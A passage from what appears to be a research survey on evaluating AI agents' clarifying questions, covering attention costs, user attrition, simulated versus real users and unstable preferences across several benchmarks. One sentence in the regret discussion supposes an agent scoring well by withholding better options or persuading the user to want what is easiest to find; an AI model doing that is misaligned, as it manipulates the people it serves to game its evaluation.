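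To check the measure, two professional annotators compared 120 pairs of conversations without knowing their costs. In 60 of the pairs, both conversations had the same number of questions and a similar length, but their costs differed by at least half a unit. Leaving out ties, the annotators judged the conversation with the higher cost more tiring in 75.0% of their answers. The usefulness score alone matched their answers almost as often, at 73.6%, while the number of words in the questions matched them little more often than chance, at 56.7%. In the other 60 pairs, one conversation had more questions, and the annotators found it more tiring overall in only 62.5% of their answers.

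These results suggest that pointless questions tire people more than long ones. But they rest on two annotators who read conversations between an agent and a simulated user and didn't have to answer any questions themselves. In *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026), 897 paid participants shopped for clothes with an AI assistant and, after each conversation, rated their own frustration turn by turn. Outside readers' ratings had a correlation of only 0.12 with the shoppers' own, and a language model's ratings had a correlation of 0.17. The readers' and the model's ratings agreed much more with each other, at 0.49. Agreement between annotators and an automatic score therefore doesn't show that the score reflects what users feel. Zhang and colleagues call for studies in which users deal with the agents and report their own fatigue and willingness to continue.

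They also tested eight models on customer-service tasks, where agents with no cap asked 2.84 questions per session. A cap of three questions reduced the demand on users' attention by 36% and kept 80% of the reward that asking adds. A cap of one reduced the demand by 73% but kept only 49% of that reward. Simply telling the agents to ask sparingly reduced it by 16%. A user is better off with a cap if she values a unit of her attention at more than about 0.02, on a scale where a perfect task is worth 1.

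The attention cost is a finer measure of effort, but it doesn't model irritation. It adds up the questions one by one, so the tenth counts for no more than the first if the two are equally clear and useful. The budget also resets each session, and the agent's memory lasts only one session, so a user who has been asked three questions a day for a month is treated the same as a new one.

### Users who leave for good

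Research on recommendation systems has a longer history of modelling when users leave. Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits*, point out that in standard models a system's choices affect its rewards but not how long the user stays. In their model, a dissatisfied user may leave and never return.

Other models differ in what makes the user leave. *Sequential Choice Bandits with Feedback for Personalizing users' experience* (2021) gives each user a fixed stock of patience. Every unsatisfactory action uses up one unit, and the user leaves when none remain. In *Exploration, Exploitation, and Engagement in Multi-Armed Bandits with Abandonment* (Yang, Liu and Ying, 2022), the chance of leaving depends on both the current recommendation and the user's past experience. The paper's algorithms try uncertain options more often after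 the user has liked something and less often after a disappointment. A comparable policy for asking questions would save the less urgent ones until after a task has gone well.

None of these models involves an agent that asks questions, but an evaluator could adapt them by replacing a bad recommendation with an unwelcome question.

### Ten questions in total or two per session

The choice of model can determine which asking policy scores higher. Suppose an agent carries out ten tasks for a user, one per session, and can ask about ten preferences. Each task is worth 0.4, plus 0.05 for each preference the agent knows. Each answered question carries a penalty of 0.15. One policy asks all ten questions in the first session, and the other asks two in each of the first five sessions.

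| User | All ten at the start | Two per session |
|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Tolerates ten questions in total | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Tolerates two per session, then wants the agent to get on with the task | 4.7 | 6.5 |
| Tolerates two per session, then gives up on the agent | −0.3 | 6.5 |

If a user tolerates ten questions in total, asking them all at the start is better because every answer helps with all ten tasks. If she instead tolerates two questions per session, asking everything at the start gets only two answers, and spreading the questions out is better. She would have answered 20 questions over the ten sessions, twice as many as the first user. An evaluator whose simulated user always answers, with a fixed penalty per question, sees only the first case and recommends asking everything at the start.

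Under a third policy, the agent could ask until the user objects and then resume in the next session. This would match the better policy in each of the first three rows, but in the last row the agent would lose the user in the first session. *Learning with Abandonment* (2018) similarly concludes that searching for a user's hidden limit is worthless if the user leaves for good as soon as the platform crosses it. To learn where such limits usually lie, a platform needs data from many users.

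An overall limit on questions also gives the agent a reason to save some. An agent that uses all ten on the first day can't ask again when the user's preferences change. Asking only eight at the start lowers the total from 7.5 to 6.8, so saving two is worthwhile if they are likely to add more than 0.7 later. ActiveWebPref can't test this trade-off because its question limit resets with every task.

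### Simulated users stay too long

Simulated users that can leave a conversation may not leave when a person would. In *SIM-UT* (2026), which tests medical chatbots, simulated patients could end the chat early, but they did so mainly when they were satisfied. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) models impatience as insults, threats and demands to hurry, which can make a simulated user sound fed up without making it answer fewer questions. Simulated users are also more polite than people by default, which *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes as creating an "easy mode" for agents. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), simulated users used polite phrases in 39.2% of their turns, compared with 19.9% for people.

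These comparisons don't show whether simulated users stay when real ones would leave. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, had data from 2,790 conversations between a language-model sales agent and parents using a Chinese matchmaking service. The parents were free to leave, and 793 of the conversations ended in a payment. At several points in 374 of these conversations, Chen gave Claude the exchange so far and the customer's profile and had it write the customer's next message. A language model then classified the real and simulated messages by how close the customer seemed to buying.

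Among customers who never bought anything, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. Where one real parent had written "Busy", the simulated parent asked about the price. The agent's neutral probes are the closest thing to clarifying questions in this data. Real customers resisted after 10.6% of them and simulated customers after 2.4%, though with only 85 cases the difference could be due to chance.

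Chen also tried telling the simulator that it could be uninterested, impatient or silent. Simulated non-buyers then resisted almost as often as real ones, but simulated buyers seemed less willing than real buyers. The model could act uninterested but couldn't identify which customers should be. Such a simulator would mislead an evaluator despite having the right average patience, because it would penalise an agent for questions that a willing user would have answered.

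This evidence comes from one company's sales pitches, and people who have given their own assistant a task have more reason to keep talking than people hearing a pitch. Chen also compared single messages within real conversations, so the study measures reluctance, not whether people end the conversation.

Learning from real conversations seems to make simulated users more realistic than instructions do. Meshi and colleagues built one simulator that was told to quit if it felt overly annoyed, and two that drew on conversations between real shoppers and a helpful assistant. When all three were tested with a deliberately unhelpful assistant, the two with human data reacted more like people, showing more frustration and accepting fewer recommendations, although they had no examples of anyone dealing with a bad assistant. But a language model inferred that frustration from the text, and the shoppers'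 own ratings show that such inferences are weak.

### People prompted for days or weeks

No study has measured how people's patience changes as a language-model agent asks about their preferences for weeks or months. *Having Lunch Now* (2025) tested a daily planning agent with twelve graduate students, but the researchers considered the study too short to show how engagement changes over time.

Studies of teaching robots are closer in content but even shorter. In *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), 18 people tidied household objects while wearing smart glasses, through which a robot asked who owned each object or how they used it. The robot could ask up to three questions per object. Overall workload was similar whether the robot asked questions during the tidying, asked them afterwards or was taught without asking any. Some participants felt interrupted by questions during the task,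 yet 11 of the 18 liked that version best. The questions also spared people the work of figuring out what information the robot still lacked, so a question can reduce effort as well as add to it. But each person took part for only about an hour, which is too short to show whether the questions would become annoying.

Psychologists have much longer records from *experience sampling*, in which people answer short questionnaires on their phones several times a day. Hasselhorn, Ottenstein and Lischetzke (2021), in *The effects of assessment intensity on participant burden, compliance, within-person variance*, randomly assigned 313 students to three or nine questionnaires a day for a week. Those given nine found the study more burdensome but answered just as large a share of the questionnaires. People can therefore become more irritated without being more likely to leave, and a simulator that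 derives one from the other may get both wrong.

In a second experiment, 282 students answered either 33 or 82 items three times a day for two weeks. Students given the longer version didn't report more burden or miss more questionnaires, but their mood ratings varied less from one questionnaire to the next. This may be because tired people give more routine answers, in which case the quality of answers can fall before anyone complains or leaves.

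In *Social Support Predicts Differential Use, but not Differential Effectiveness, of Expressive Suppression*, adults in Melbourne received about nine surveys a day for three weeks and answered 84% of them on average. They earned up to 150 Australian dollars, depending on how many surveys they completed, and knew when the study would end. An assistant's users lack these reasons to continue, so response rates from paid studies like this one probably overstate their patience.

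People seem to accept prompts for longer when the prompts help them directly. *Interacting with Alexa* (2026) follows one person with Down syndrome, who acted on about 95% of 1,350 spoken prompts over nine months. In *Designing for the Moment* (2026), 22 people received a daily suggestion for a one-minute activity for two weeks. Eight responded every day, but four had dropped out by the end. Neither study measured tolerance for questions, though, because reminders and suggestions don't ask people to explain what they want.

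A field study of a coding assistant shows how users can seem patient because the impatient ones have left. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, recorded how professional developers responded to 229 unprompted offers of help over five days. Developers accepted 52% of the offers that came just after they had saved a finished piece of work, but dismissed 62% of those that came just after they had rejected an AI edit. These rates stayed stable over the five days, while the number of active users fell from 18 to 8. If the people who disliked the offers stopped using the assistant, the acceptance rate among the rest would hold steady or rise. The study doesn't establish why people stopped, and some may just have been busy.

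### Agreeing without reading

Permission prompts are the closest equivalent to repeated questions from today's agents. Coding agents often ask before they run a command or change a file, and many users stop paying attention. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants had used the "Always Allow" button just to make prompts go away, and only three read prompts carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of incidents with agents. In 80 of them, users had switched on automatic approval when the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session. Because the sample includes only incidents, it doesn't show how common automatic approval is among users in general.

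A user who is tired of questions may keep using the agent but approve whatever it proposes, so her answers no longer reveal what she wants. Interviews with software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. An agent that stores each approval as a preference would then become more confident without good evidence, and so ask fewer questions. A test would reproduce this only if the simulated user started agreeing to every proposal after too many questions, while its hidden profile stayed the same.

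## How do inconsistent or unformed preferences affect the evaluation?

A user who approves everything out of fatigue still has preferences, even if her answers no longer reveal them. Evaluators usually assume more than that. They give each simulated user a fixed profile, so a question about seats has one correct answer, and the user gives it whenever and however the agent asks. Real people depart from this in three ways:

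- They answer the same question differently at different times. A user may say "aisle" on Monday and "window" on Thursday, though nothing has changed.
- Their answer depends on the wording of the question or the order of the options. Paying $40 to avoid a stopover is the same choice as accepting a stopover to save $40, but it may not get the same answer.
- They may have no preference until someone asks, and then make one up on the spot.

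Changing a simulated user's profile on a schedule, as in the PAHF experiments, doesn't test inconsistent or unformed preferences, because the user has firm preferences both before and after the change.

### How often people contradict themselves

Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of the models' replies. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ask whether such ratings reflect real preferences, and define four tests. A person with a real preference should give about the same answer at different times, under different wordings and with the options in a different order. Their answers to different questions about the same value should also be consistent with each other. Two ratings within 15 points of each other on a 100-point scale can count as the same.

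The researchers measured consistency over time with PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot replies. The same person's ratings of two near-identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs, or 20%. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The 20% figure may overstate how often people contradicted themselves, because the prompt or the reply differed slightly in 71 of the 136 pairs, and some of those may have deserved different scores.

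To test the effect of wording, Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI were. One researcher picked out three pairs of requests as having the same meaning in different words, and 16.7% of the 281 paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. The share was 5% for a harmless pair about executives at Goldman Sachs and 24% for a pair about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. Not all of the pairs are convincingly equivalent. In one, the first version asks how to find weaknesses in an app without exploiting them, and the second asks for detailed steps. Nobody rated the same wording twice, so some of the difference may be variation over time. They give no rate for the effect of order.

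Ratings of harm are also very different from preferences about seats and hotels. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) report a better retest in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They had 1,052 American adults answer the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on attitudes, twice in two weeks. People repeated 79.5% of their answers. Some of the other answers presumably differed because people had changed their minds, which is why *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) treats retest figures as a lower limit on people's reliability.

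People repeated their answers 79.5% of the time, which gives a rough estimate of how often a single answer is wrong. If every question had two options and every person had a settled view that they misreported 12% of the time, they would repeat their answers in 0.88² + 0.12² ≈ 79% of cases. The estimate is rough because most survey questions have more than two options.

Simulated people answer more consistently than real people. Park and colleagues also ran their simulations a second time, and their published figures imply a correlation of more than 0.9 between the two runs, where 1 is perfect agreement. For people who answered twice, the correlation was 0.76 on questions with ordered answers and 0.88 on yes-or-no questions. Language models can still be inconsistent in other ways. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) finds that their judgements about what a person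 would prefer depend on the form of the question, but it does not establish whether people are inconsistent on the same comparisons. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a language model will reproduce human inconsistency on its own.

### Shoppers who can't answer yet

A clarifying question is of little use if the user doesn't know enough to answer it. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, built a model of such users, called CoPref, and a shopping benchmark, COSHOP. CoPref borrows three categories from economics:

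- *Search features*, such as price, are ones on which the user can state a preference when asked.
- *Experience features* are ones on which she has to see examples first.
- *Credence features* are ones that need an explanation, such as the difference between viscose and lyocell fabric.

The researchers tested this on 25 people, recruited by word of mouth, who imagined buying a sweater. For each of ten features, participants could state a preference, say they didn't care, or ask for examples or an explanation. All 25 asked for help with at least one feature. They stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after reading an explanation.

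People often can't answer straight away, but the study doesn't show that the answers they eventually gave were stable. The researchers counted any written preference as a success. They didn't repeat the questions later or check the answers against an actual choice of sweater.

In COSHOP, an agent talks to a simulated shopper for up to five turns, searches a catalogue of clothes, films or books, and recommends five items. The shopper picks one, using only the preferences it has formed by then. The agent succeeds if the shopper picks the target, an item that a real customer bought or rated highly.

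GPT-5.2 succeeded 57.0% of the time when a question was enough to uncover any preference, but 27.7% of the time with CoPref shoppers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 94.3% when it was given every preference in advance and 27.6% when it had to help the shopper find them. None of the five models volunteered explanations, so none of them uncovered any preferences about credence features.

Better examples helped more than background knowledge did. When Saracay and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 mini's descriptions of example items with full catalogue entries, its success rate rose from 36% to 46%. (Reading those entries also takes effort, which a question count would leave out.) They also gave two models the shopper's past purchases or ratings. Both models did worse in all three catalogues, according to the results table, although the researchers describe the gains as minimal.

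In COSHOP, the target item determines what a shopper wants before the conversation starts, so she doesn't really construct her preferences. The agent only affects how many of them she becomes aware of. Once she has formed a preference, it never changes. Saracay and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences may be less stable.

The simulation is also crude in deciding what kind of help each shopper needs. It sorts features into categories for each shopper by comparing her past purchases with the catalogue, so all 100 book buyers need an explanation before they can have a preference about the author. In the human study, gender was the only feature that fell into the same category for everyone. The language model that identifies the feature a question refers to was right for only 74% of questions.

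### Preferences that wait for the right option

*ACCORD* (2026) has 100 shopping and 100 travel scenarios in which some preferences are *triggered*. The simulated user reveals them only after the agent names the specific feature, not in response to a general question such as "Anything else?" For example, a runner who has never heard of carbon-fibre plates may want them once the agent mentions a shoe that has them.

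Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest model in the test, averaged 0.80 in shopping and 0.88 in travel for satisfying ordinary unstated preferences, but 0.23 and 0.65 for triggered ones. The paper calls triggered preferences the hardest type for every model in both domains, but its results support this only for shopping. In travel, three of the five models did worse when the user's first choice was unavailable and the agent had to negotiate a second than they did on triggered preferences.

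Part of the low score comes from the simulator. In tests, the simulated user revealed a triggered preference in only 78% of the shopping cases and 75% of the travel cases where the agent had just raised the right option. An agent could therefore do everything right and still not learn the preference.

ACCORD also removes inconsistency by design. A second language model checks each reply against the user's script and the conversation so far, and has the simulator rewrite any reply that contradicts them, up to five times. If a simulated shopper with a firm limit of $80 started to want a $95 pair, the checker would treat that as an error, though real shoppers do this fairly often.

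Other benchmarks, including *iPrefBench*, also favor simulated users that stick to their profiles. The simulated user in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) can express only a fixed set of preferences and otherwise tells the agent to use its best judgement. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025), the simulated user says "I don't know" when the profile has no answer, which the researchers interpret as having no preference. These rules make tests repeatable, and *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* states that it doesn't aim to imitate real users. But the rules leave no way to distinguish a user who has no preference from one who hasn't formed one yet.

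### Close options and unreliable answers

An older remedy for inconsistent answers, from robotics, is to expect more errors when the options are close. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that must learn how fast to move its arm, between 0 and 10 metres per second. To halve the range, it could ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1, but few people could tell the two apart.

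In their model, if options A and B are worth a and b to the person, the chance that she picks A is

e^a / (e^a + e^b)

If A is better by 2 units, she picks it 88% of the time. If it is better by only 0.2 units, she picks it 55% of the time, which is close to chance.

The robot then chooses the question with the highest expected *information gain*, which is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will answer minus the person's own uncertainty in answering. The 4.9-or-5.1 question scores badly because both uncertainties are high. A popular earlier method did not account for the person's uncertainty, and Bıyık and colleagues prove that it would rate a choice between two identical options as highly as any other question. They also add an "About Equal" answer and have the robot stop when no question is informative enough to be worth asking.

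The researchers tested the method with 15 people on two simulated tasks, driving a car and tossing an object into a basket, and with 12 people on a real robot arm. Each participant answered 15 questions from each method without knowing which was which. People found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings. The researchers compared the learned behaviour only in the two simulations, where people preferred what the robot had learned from the information-gain questions.

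These studies support asking easier questions, but they provide little evidence about how inconsistent people are. Participants first ranked the features of the task so that they would answer consistently. They also had to pick one of the two options each time, so the "About Equal" answer was tested only in simulation.

An evaluator could easily give a simulated user this kind of noise. *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2020) did so for robots that choose paths. The robot asked about pairs of paths where a wrong guess would matter most. It assumed that 15% of answers would be wrong regardless of the question, but the simulated users made more errors when the two paths were close. In the driving task, they had a 94% chance of answering the robot's questions correctly, compared with 84% for questions chosen by information gain. The study had no human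 participants.

Wilde and colleagues also score the robot on the path it takes, because different estimates of a person's preferences can lead to the same path. Similarly, for an assistant, a wrong answer about seats does no harm unless it changes a booking.

If errors are most common between options the user likes almost equally, they should usually do little harm, because a user who barely prefers the aisle loses little in a window seat. They can do more harm when the agent reuses an answer. She may say "window" while booking a one-hour flight, when she hardly cares where she sits, and the agent may then apply that answer to a ten-hour flight, when she does care.

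### A wrong answer is wrong every time

In the seat example from the first section, a question carries a penalty of 0.15 and the answer adds 0.05 to each booking, so it pays for itself after three uses. Now suppose the stored answer is wrong 10% of the time, and a wrong answer costs as much as a right one gains. The expected value per use is

0.9 × 0.05 − 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.04

and the question needs 0.15 / 0.04 = 3.75 uses to repay its penalty, which in practice means four.

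| Chance that the answer is wrong | Value per use | Uses needed | Total after four bookings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.05 | 3 | +0.05 |
| 10% | 0.04 | 3.75 | +0.01 |
| 20% | 0.03 | 5 | −0.03 |
| 30% | 0.02 | 7.5 | −0.07 |

The +0.01 is an average over two different outcomes. Over four bookings, nine users in ten gain 0.05, while the tenth loses 0.35 because the agent repeats the same mistake on every flight. If she notices the mistake, her corrections could limit the loss.

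With these values, asking again to confirm an answer is rarely worthwhile. Asking a second question, and a third if the first two answers disagree, lowers the error rate from 10% to 2.8%, assuming errors are independent. That adds 0.0072 per use but incurs an average extra penalty of 0.177, so it takes about 25 uses to offset the penalty.

Answer errors could also change which policy wins a benchmark. In ActiveWebPref, where the simulated user never gives a wrong answer, APA beat current-task valuation by 0.091 over ten tasks by asking more questions, each with a fairly small benefit. Suppose both agents asked the same questions as before, but a fixed share of the answers were wrong, and each wrong answer lost as much as a right one gained. APA's lead would shrink to 0.040 with 10% of answers wrong and disappear at about 18%. The survey retest suggested an error rate of around 12%, so APA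 might still win, but by a small margin.

Unreliable answers are another reason for the agent to wait to ask a question until a task needs the answer. The agent can then show the user real flights or hotels, and the sweater study suggests that many people need to see examples before they can say what they want.

### Regret without a fixed target

Noise models still assume that each answer reflects a true preference. Calculating cumulative regret also requires one, because the evaluator has to know which choice would have been best for the user. For a real person, at least three things could count as the true preference: the answer she gave, the choice she makes when she sees the options, and her considered judgement, perhaps after the trip.

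Suppose a user tells her agent in March that she wants quiet hotels. In June, looking at photographs, she picks a central hotel over a quiet one. After the trip, she thinks the quiet one would have been better. An agent that followed her March answer would have booked the quiet hotel, while one that showed her both would have booked the central one. As before, the right hotel is worth 1 and the wrong one 0.4.

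| What counts as right | Regret of the agent that follows the answer | Regret of the agent that shows both |
|---|---|---|
| Her answer in March | 0 | 0.6 |
| Her choice in June | 0.6 | 0 |
| Her judgement after the trip | 0 | 0.6 |

With a fixed profile, all three rows are the same, so the problem never comes up.

If a user's preferences are merely inconsistent, the evaluation can use their average as the target. A user who would pick the quiet hotel 75% of the time has a weak preference for it, and booking it is worth 0.85 on average, compared with 0.55 for the central hotel. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this reasoning for some unstable preferences, but reject it when the user has no preference to average or when the user's answers depend on how the question is worded.

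Averaging doesn't help when the agent's own questions create the preference. A user who would have been happy with ordinary shoes may want carbon-fibre plates once an agent mentions them. If regret is measured against what the user wants at the end, an agent that mentions the plates and one that doesn't can both have zero regret, even if the first agent's user paid twice as much.

ACCORD counts the silent agent's result as a loss because its score includes preferences the user never formed. That is reasonable if the standard is what she would want once she knew about the plates, but the evaluator has then decided for her that she would want them. Judging the agent by whether she is satisfied with what she knows has a worse flaw. An agent could score well by never telling her about anything better, or by persuading her to want whatever is easiest to find.

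I would not expect any single target to settle this.

 

Evaluators can score each policy against more than one target and report whether the ranking changes. In studies with real people, they can also repeat a few questions to see how stable the answers are, as Ghafouri and colleagues recommend. Discarding inconsistent people is risky because their judgments may differ from other people's in systematic ways. In the harm ratings, the less consistent raters tended to judge requests as less harmful, and removing them reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts.

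## Do simulated users answer as people do, and does it change the scores?

Simulated users tend to give more information in each message than people do and cause fewer difficulties, so most of them make agents look more capable. The best evidence comes from two studies of τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles a simulated customer's airline or shop request and a program checks the final state of the database. In both studies, people read a simulated customer's instructions and played the customer themselves.

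### 451 people and 31 simulators

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compares human and simulated customers on 165 τ-bench tasks. The researchers recruited 451 adults in three separate groups, so each task had three human conversations. They then had 31 language models play the customer on the same tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with one, so an evaluator who relied on these simulators would underestimate how often the agent fails with people.

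Four models trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation produced rates below the human rate. The researchers attribute this to the models' difficulty following complicated role-playing instructions. One of them sometimes opened by introducing itself as the customer service agent.

The researchers also score each simulator from 0 to 100 on how closely it resembles people, by averaging six measures. People compared with other people score 92.7, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scores 76.0.

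| Measure | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style, such as politeness and length | 87.4 | 45.1 | 42.3 |
| Information given per message | 97.9 | 86.6 | 11.3 |
| Clarification and expressions of doubt | 88.0 | 74.5 | 13.5 |
| Reactions to problems | 93.5 | 87.6 | 5.9 |
| Match in the agent's success rates | 91.9 | 88.1 | 3.8 |
| Match in ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 23.1 |
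| Average | 92.7 | 76.0 | 16.7 |

Style accounts for about 42% of the total gap, but it probably matters little for testing when an agent should ask. Differences in information and clarification matter more, and together they make up a quarter of the gap. A simulator can also sound unlike a person and still produce roughly the right scores. GPT-4o scored only 31.5 for style, but agents' success rates with it were among the closest to their rates with real people.

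An agent has to ask less when the user volunteers more information. A person might open by saying she needs help with a return, while a simulated customer may give a full name, email address, order number and order date at once. UserLM-8b, one of the specially trained models, gave an average of 4.8 identifying details per message, compared with 2.6 for people. Short messages made up 1% of GPT-4o's messages and 29% of people's.

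Simulators also express doubt more often or less often than people do. People sounded unsure in 7.3% of their messages, GPT-4o in 14.6%, and UserLM-8b in 3.0%. An agent that asks a follow-up question whenever the user sounds unsure would therefore ask too often with GPT-4o and too rarely with UserLM-8b.

The researchers attribute the higher success rates to this easier behaviour. But they compared whole simulators rather than changing one habit at a time, so the study doesn't show how much of the difference comes from volunteered information. The success rates also depend on τ-bench's checking program, whose results often differed from the participants' judgments. The participants judged that 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures had succeeded, and that 33% of those it marked as successes had failed or only partly succeeded.

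Simulated ratings are no better as a substitute for human ones. GPT-5.1's ratings were 1.11 points higher than people's for the agent's human-likeness and 0.83 points higher for willingness to use the agent again, on scales with three to five options. Participants also rated the number of questions and the effort of answering them. Evaluators need such data to set a realistic penalty per question, but participants gave these ratings after a single conversation.

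Better instructions may not be enough to make a simulator behave like real users. On 50 tasks, the researchers gave GPT-5-mini a prompt based on their findings about real customers. Some of its habits became more like people's, but its overall score for resembling them fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the agent's success rates moved further from those with human users.

### The choice of simulator and the choice of people

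*Lost in Simulation* shows how much an agent's score can depend on the model that plays the user. The researchers kept GPT-4o as the agent and ran τ-bench's 115 retail tasks three times with each of four models as the customer. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers could not tell whether the 9-point spread came from better role-playing or from newer models having seen τ-bench in training.

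The comparison with people used 18 of these tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. The participants were speakers of Standard American English and of African American Vernacular English in the United States, and people under 35 in India, Kenya and Nigeria. Most groups had about 40 people for each age range, and each person did four tasks. In the table, *calibration error* is the average gap, in percentage points, between the agent's success rates with people and with simulated users at the same level of difficulty.

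| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| United States, all | 45.2% | 15.1 |
| Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The simulated success rate on these tasks averages 50%, because the six levels run from 0% to 100% in equal steps. The agent's average success rate with speakers of Standard American English was almost the same, but the simulated rates were a poor guide to which tasks were hard. On tasks where the agent had failed in every simulated run, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with these speakers. On tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with them.

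Part of this pattern may come from how the researchers chose the tasks. They sorted the tasks using only five simulated runs of each, and a task with a true success rate of 20% has a one-in-three chance of failing all five. If they also used those runs to calculate the simulated success rates, as the paper's description suggests, some of the hardest tasks would have looked easier in any new test, even with the same simulator.

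The gap between the two groups of American speakers remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. The differences between countries were not significant.

Conversations with people also failed for different reasons than those with simulated users. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind. They attributed 62.2% of the failures with people to the user and 24.5% to the agent, compared with 40.0% and 48.9% of the failures with simulated users. Role-playing may explain part of this difference. A participant who misreads her instructions may order the wrong lamp, which counts as a failure, but a real customer already knows which lamp she wants. Both studies may therefore understate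 how well agents do with real customers, though real customers also forget details and explain themselves badly.

Agents asked something in 56.3% of their messages to people and 51.8% of those to simulated users. The difference is small but consistent with simulated users leaving agents less to ask about.

### Answers that the simulator made up

Neither study reports how often a simulated user's answer was invented. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) classified the simulated users' answers in a test of nine agents that use a web browser. The 74 tasks include finding information, booking a stay and hiring a freelancer. A language model plays 44 users, such as a student, a retiree or a busy manager. It sees the full original task, rewrites the request in each user's words and answers the agent's questions.

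The agents asked 609 questions, and 78% of the answers added details not in the task, while 9% contradicted it. Runs with an answer that contradicted the task averaged 0.14, compared with 0.29 for the others, on a scale where 1 means the agent met every requirement.

The simulator isn't necessarily wrong to add a detail. It is instructed to answer as the person plausibly would when the task doesn't settle the question, and a real person would also answer such questions. But the scoring still follows the original task, so an agent can do what the user asked and fail because the evaluator's requirements never included the added detail.

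The scores of 0.14 and 0.29 also don't show that contradictory answers caused the failures, because agents asked more often on tasks they tended to fail even when they received the original instruction. Li and colleagues therefore reran the tasks with GPT-6 Astra and required it to ask at least one question before acting.

On the 36 tasks that required an action, the agent's score with the original, complete instruction fell from 0.583 to 0.472. Five tasks changed from success to failure and one from failure to success. In all five new failures, the simulated user had added a condition missing from the instruction, such as confirming by message before hiring someone. The average drop is uncertain (the 95% confidence interval for the change is −0.250 to 0), but these cases show that a made-up answer can make the agent fail a task it would otherwise have completed.

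One question in the main experiment led to four failures. The agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024. When given the original request, the agent asked no questions and succeeded.

The agents' questions were often poor too. Only 24% concerned a requirement that the user had left out, while 53% concerned one that the user had already stated. When the request came from one of the 44 simulated users, forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask questions changed its average score only from 0.434 to 0.421, which could be due to chance. If the score doesn't change after more questions, the agent may have asked about the wrong things, the simulator may have given bad answers, or both.

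### Misunderstandings that the evaluator plans

A failure is easier to interpret if the evaluator created the misunderstanding deliberately. In *Beyond Oracle Communication*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026) rewrote requests from existing shopping and customer-service benchmarks to introduce eleven kinds of flaw, such as a missing detail, a false assumption or an ambiguous phrase. In one example, a shopper wants jeans for under $20 but says only that they should fit her budget, which raises the number of matching products from 14 to 25. The researchers kept a flawed request only if two language models identified the same flaw and a run of the task confirmed its effect.

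The simulated user starts with about 10 points of patience. A question uses up 2 points and a rejected proposal uses up 4, so an agent can ask five questions, or ask three and have one proposal rejected. When too few points remain for another step, the agent has to submit its best answer. The user may also change her mind during the conversation without saying so.

A program chooses the content of each answer and a language model only words it, much as a program supplies the answers in ActiveWebPref. The misunderstanding is therefore in the request, and the answers are meant to be true when the user gives them. Users differ in how much they reveal. An "avoidant" user withholds half of their answers and starts with 8 points. A "dependent" user reveals two details per answer, has a 35% chance of volunteering another, and starts with 12 points.

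The main test used a "rational" user who never refuses a valid question. The table gives success in percent, with partial credit in online shopping.

| Agent | Online shopping | Retail service | Airline service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 52.5 | 49.9 | 46.6 |
| Simple asking | 54.8 | 67.6 | 55.3 |
| Best of ten asking methods | 58.0 | 71.6 | 59.5 |

Asking helped most in retail service, where the agent changes orders. In online shopping, one of the ten methods scored 45.6, below the agent that never asks, although Zhang and colleagues describe the benefit as consistent.

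Not asking also used up patience. In online shopping, the agent that never asks finished with an average of 4.5 points of patience left, because users rejected its proposals. The simple asking agent finished with 2.4, so it used 2.1 more points, or about one question's worth, and improved task value by 0.023. At the penalty of 0.15 per question in the earlier examples, that improvement would not have made simple asking worthwhile.

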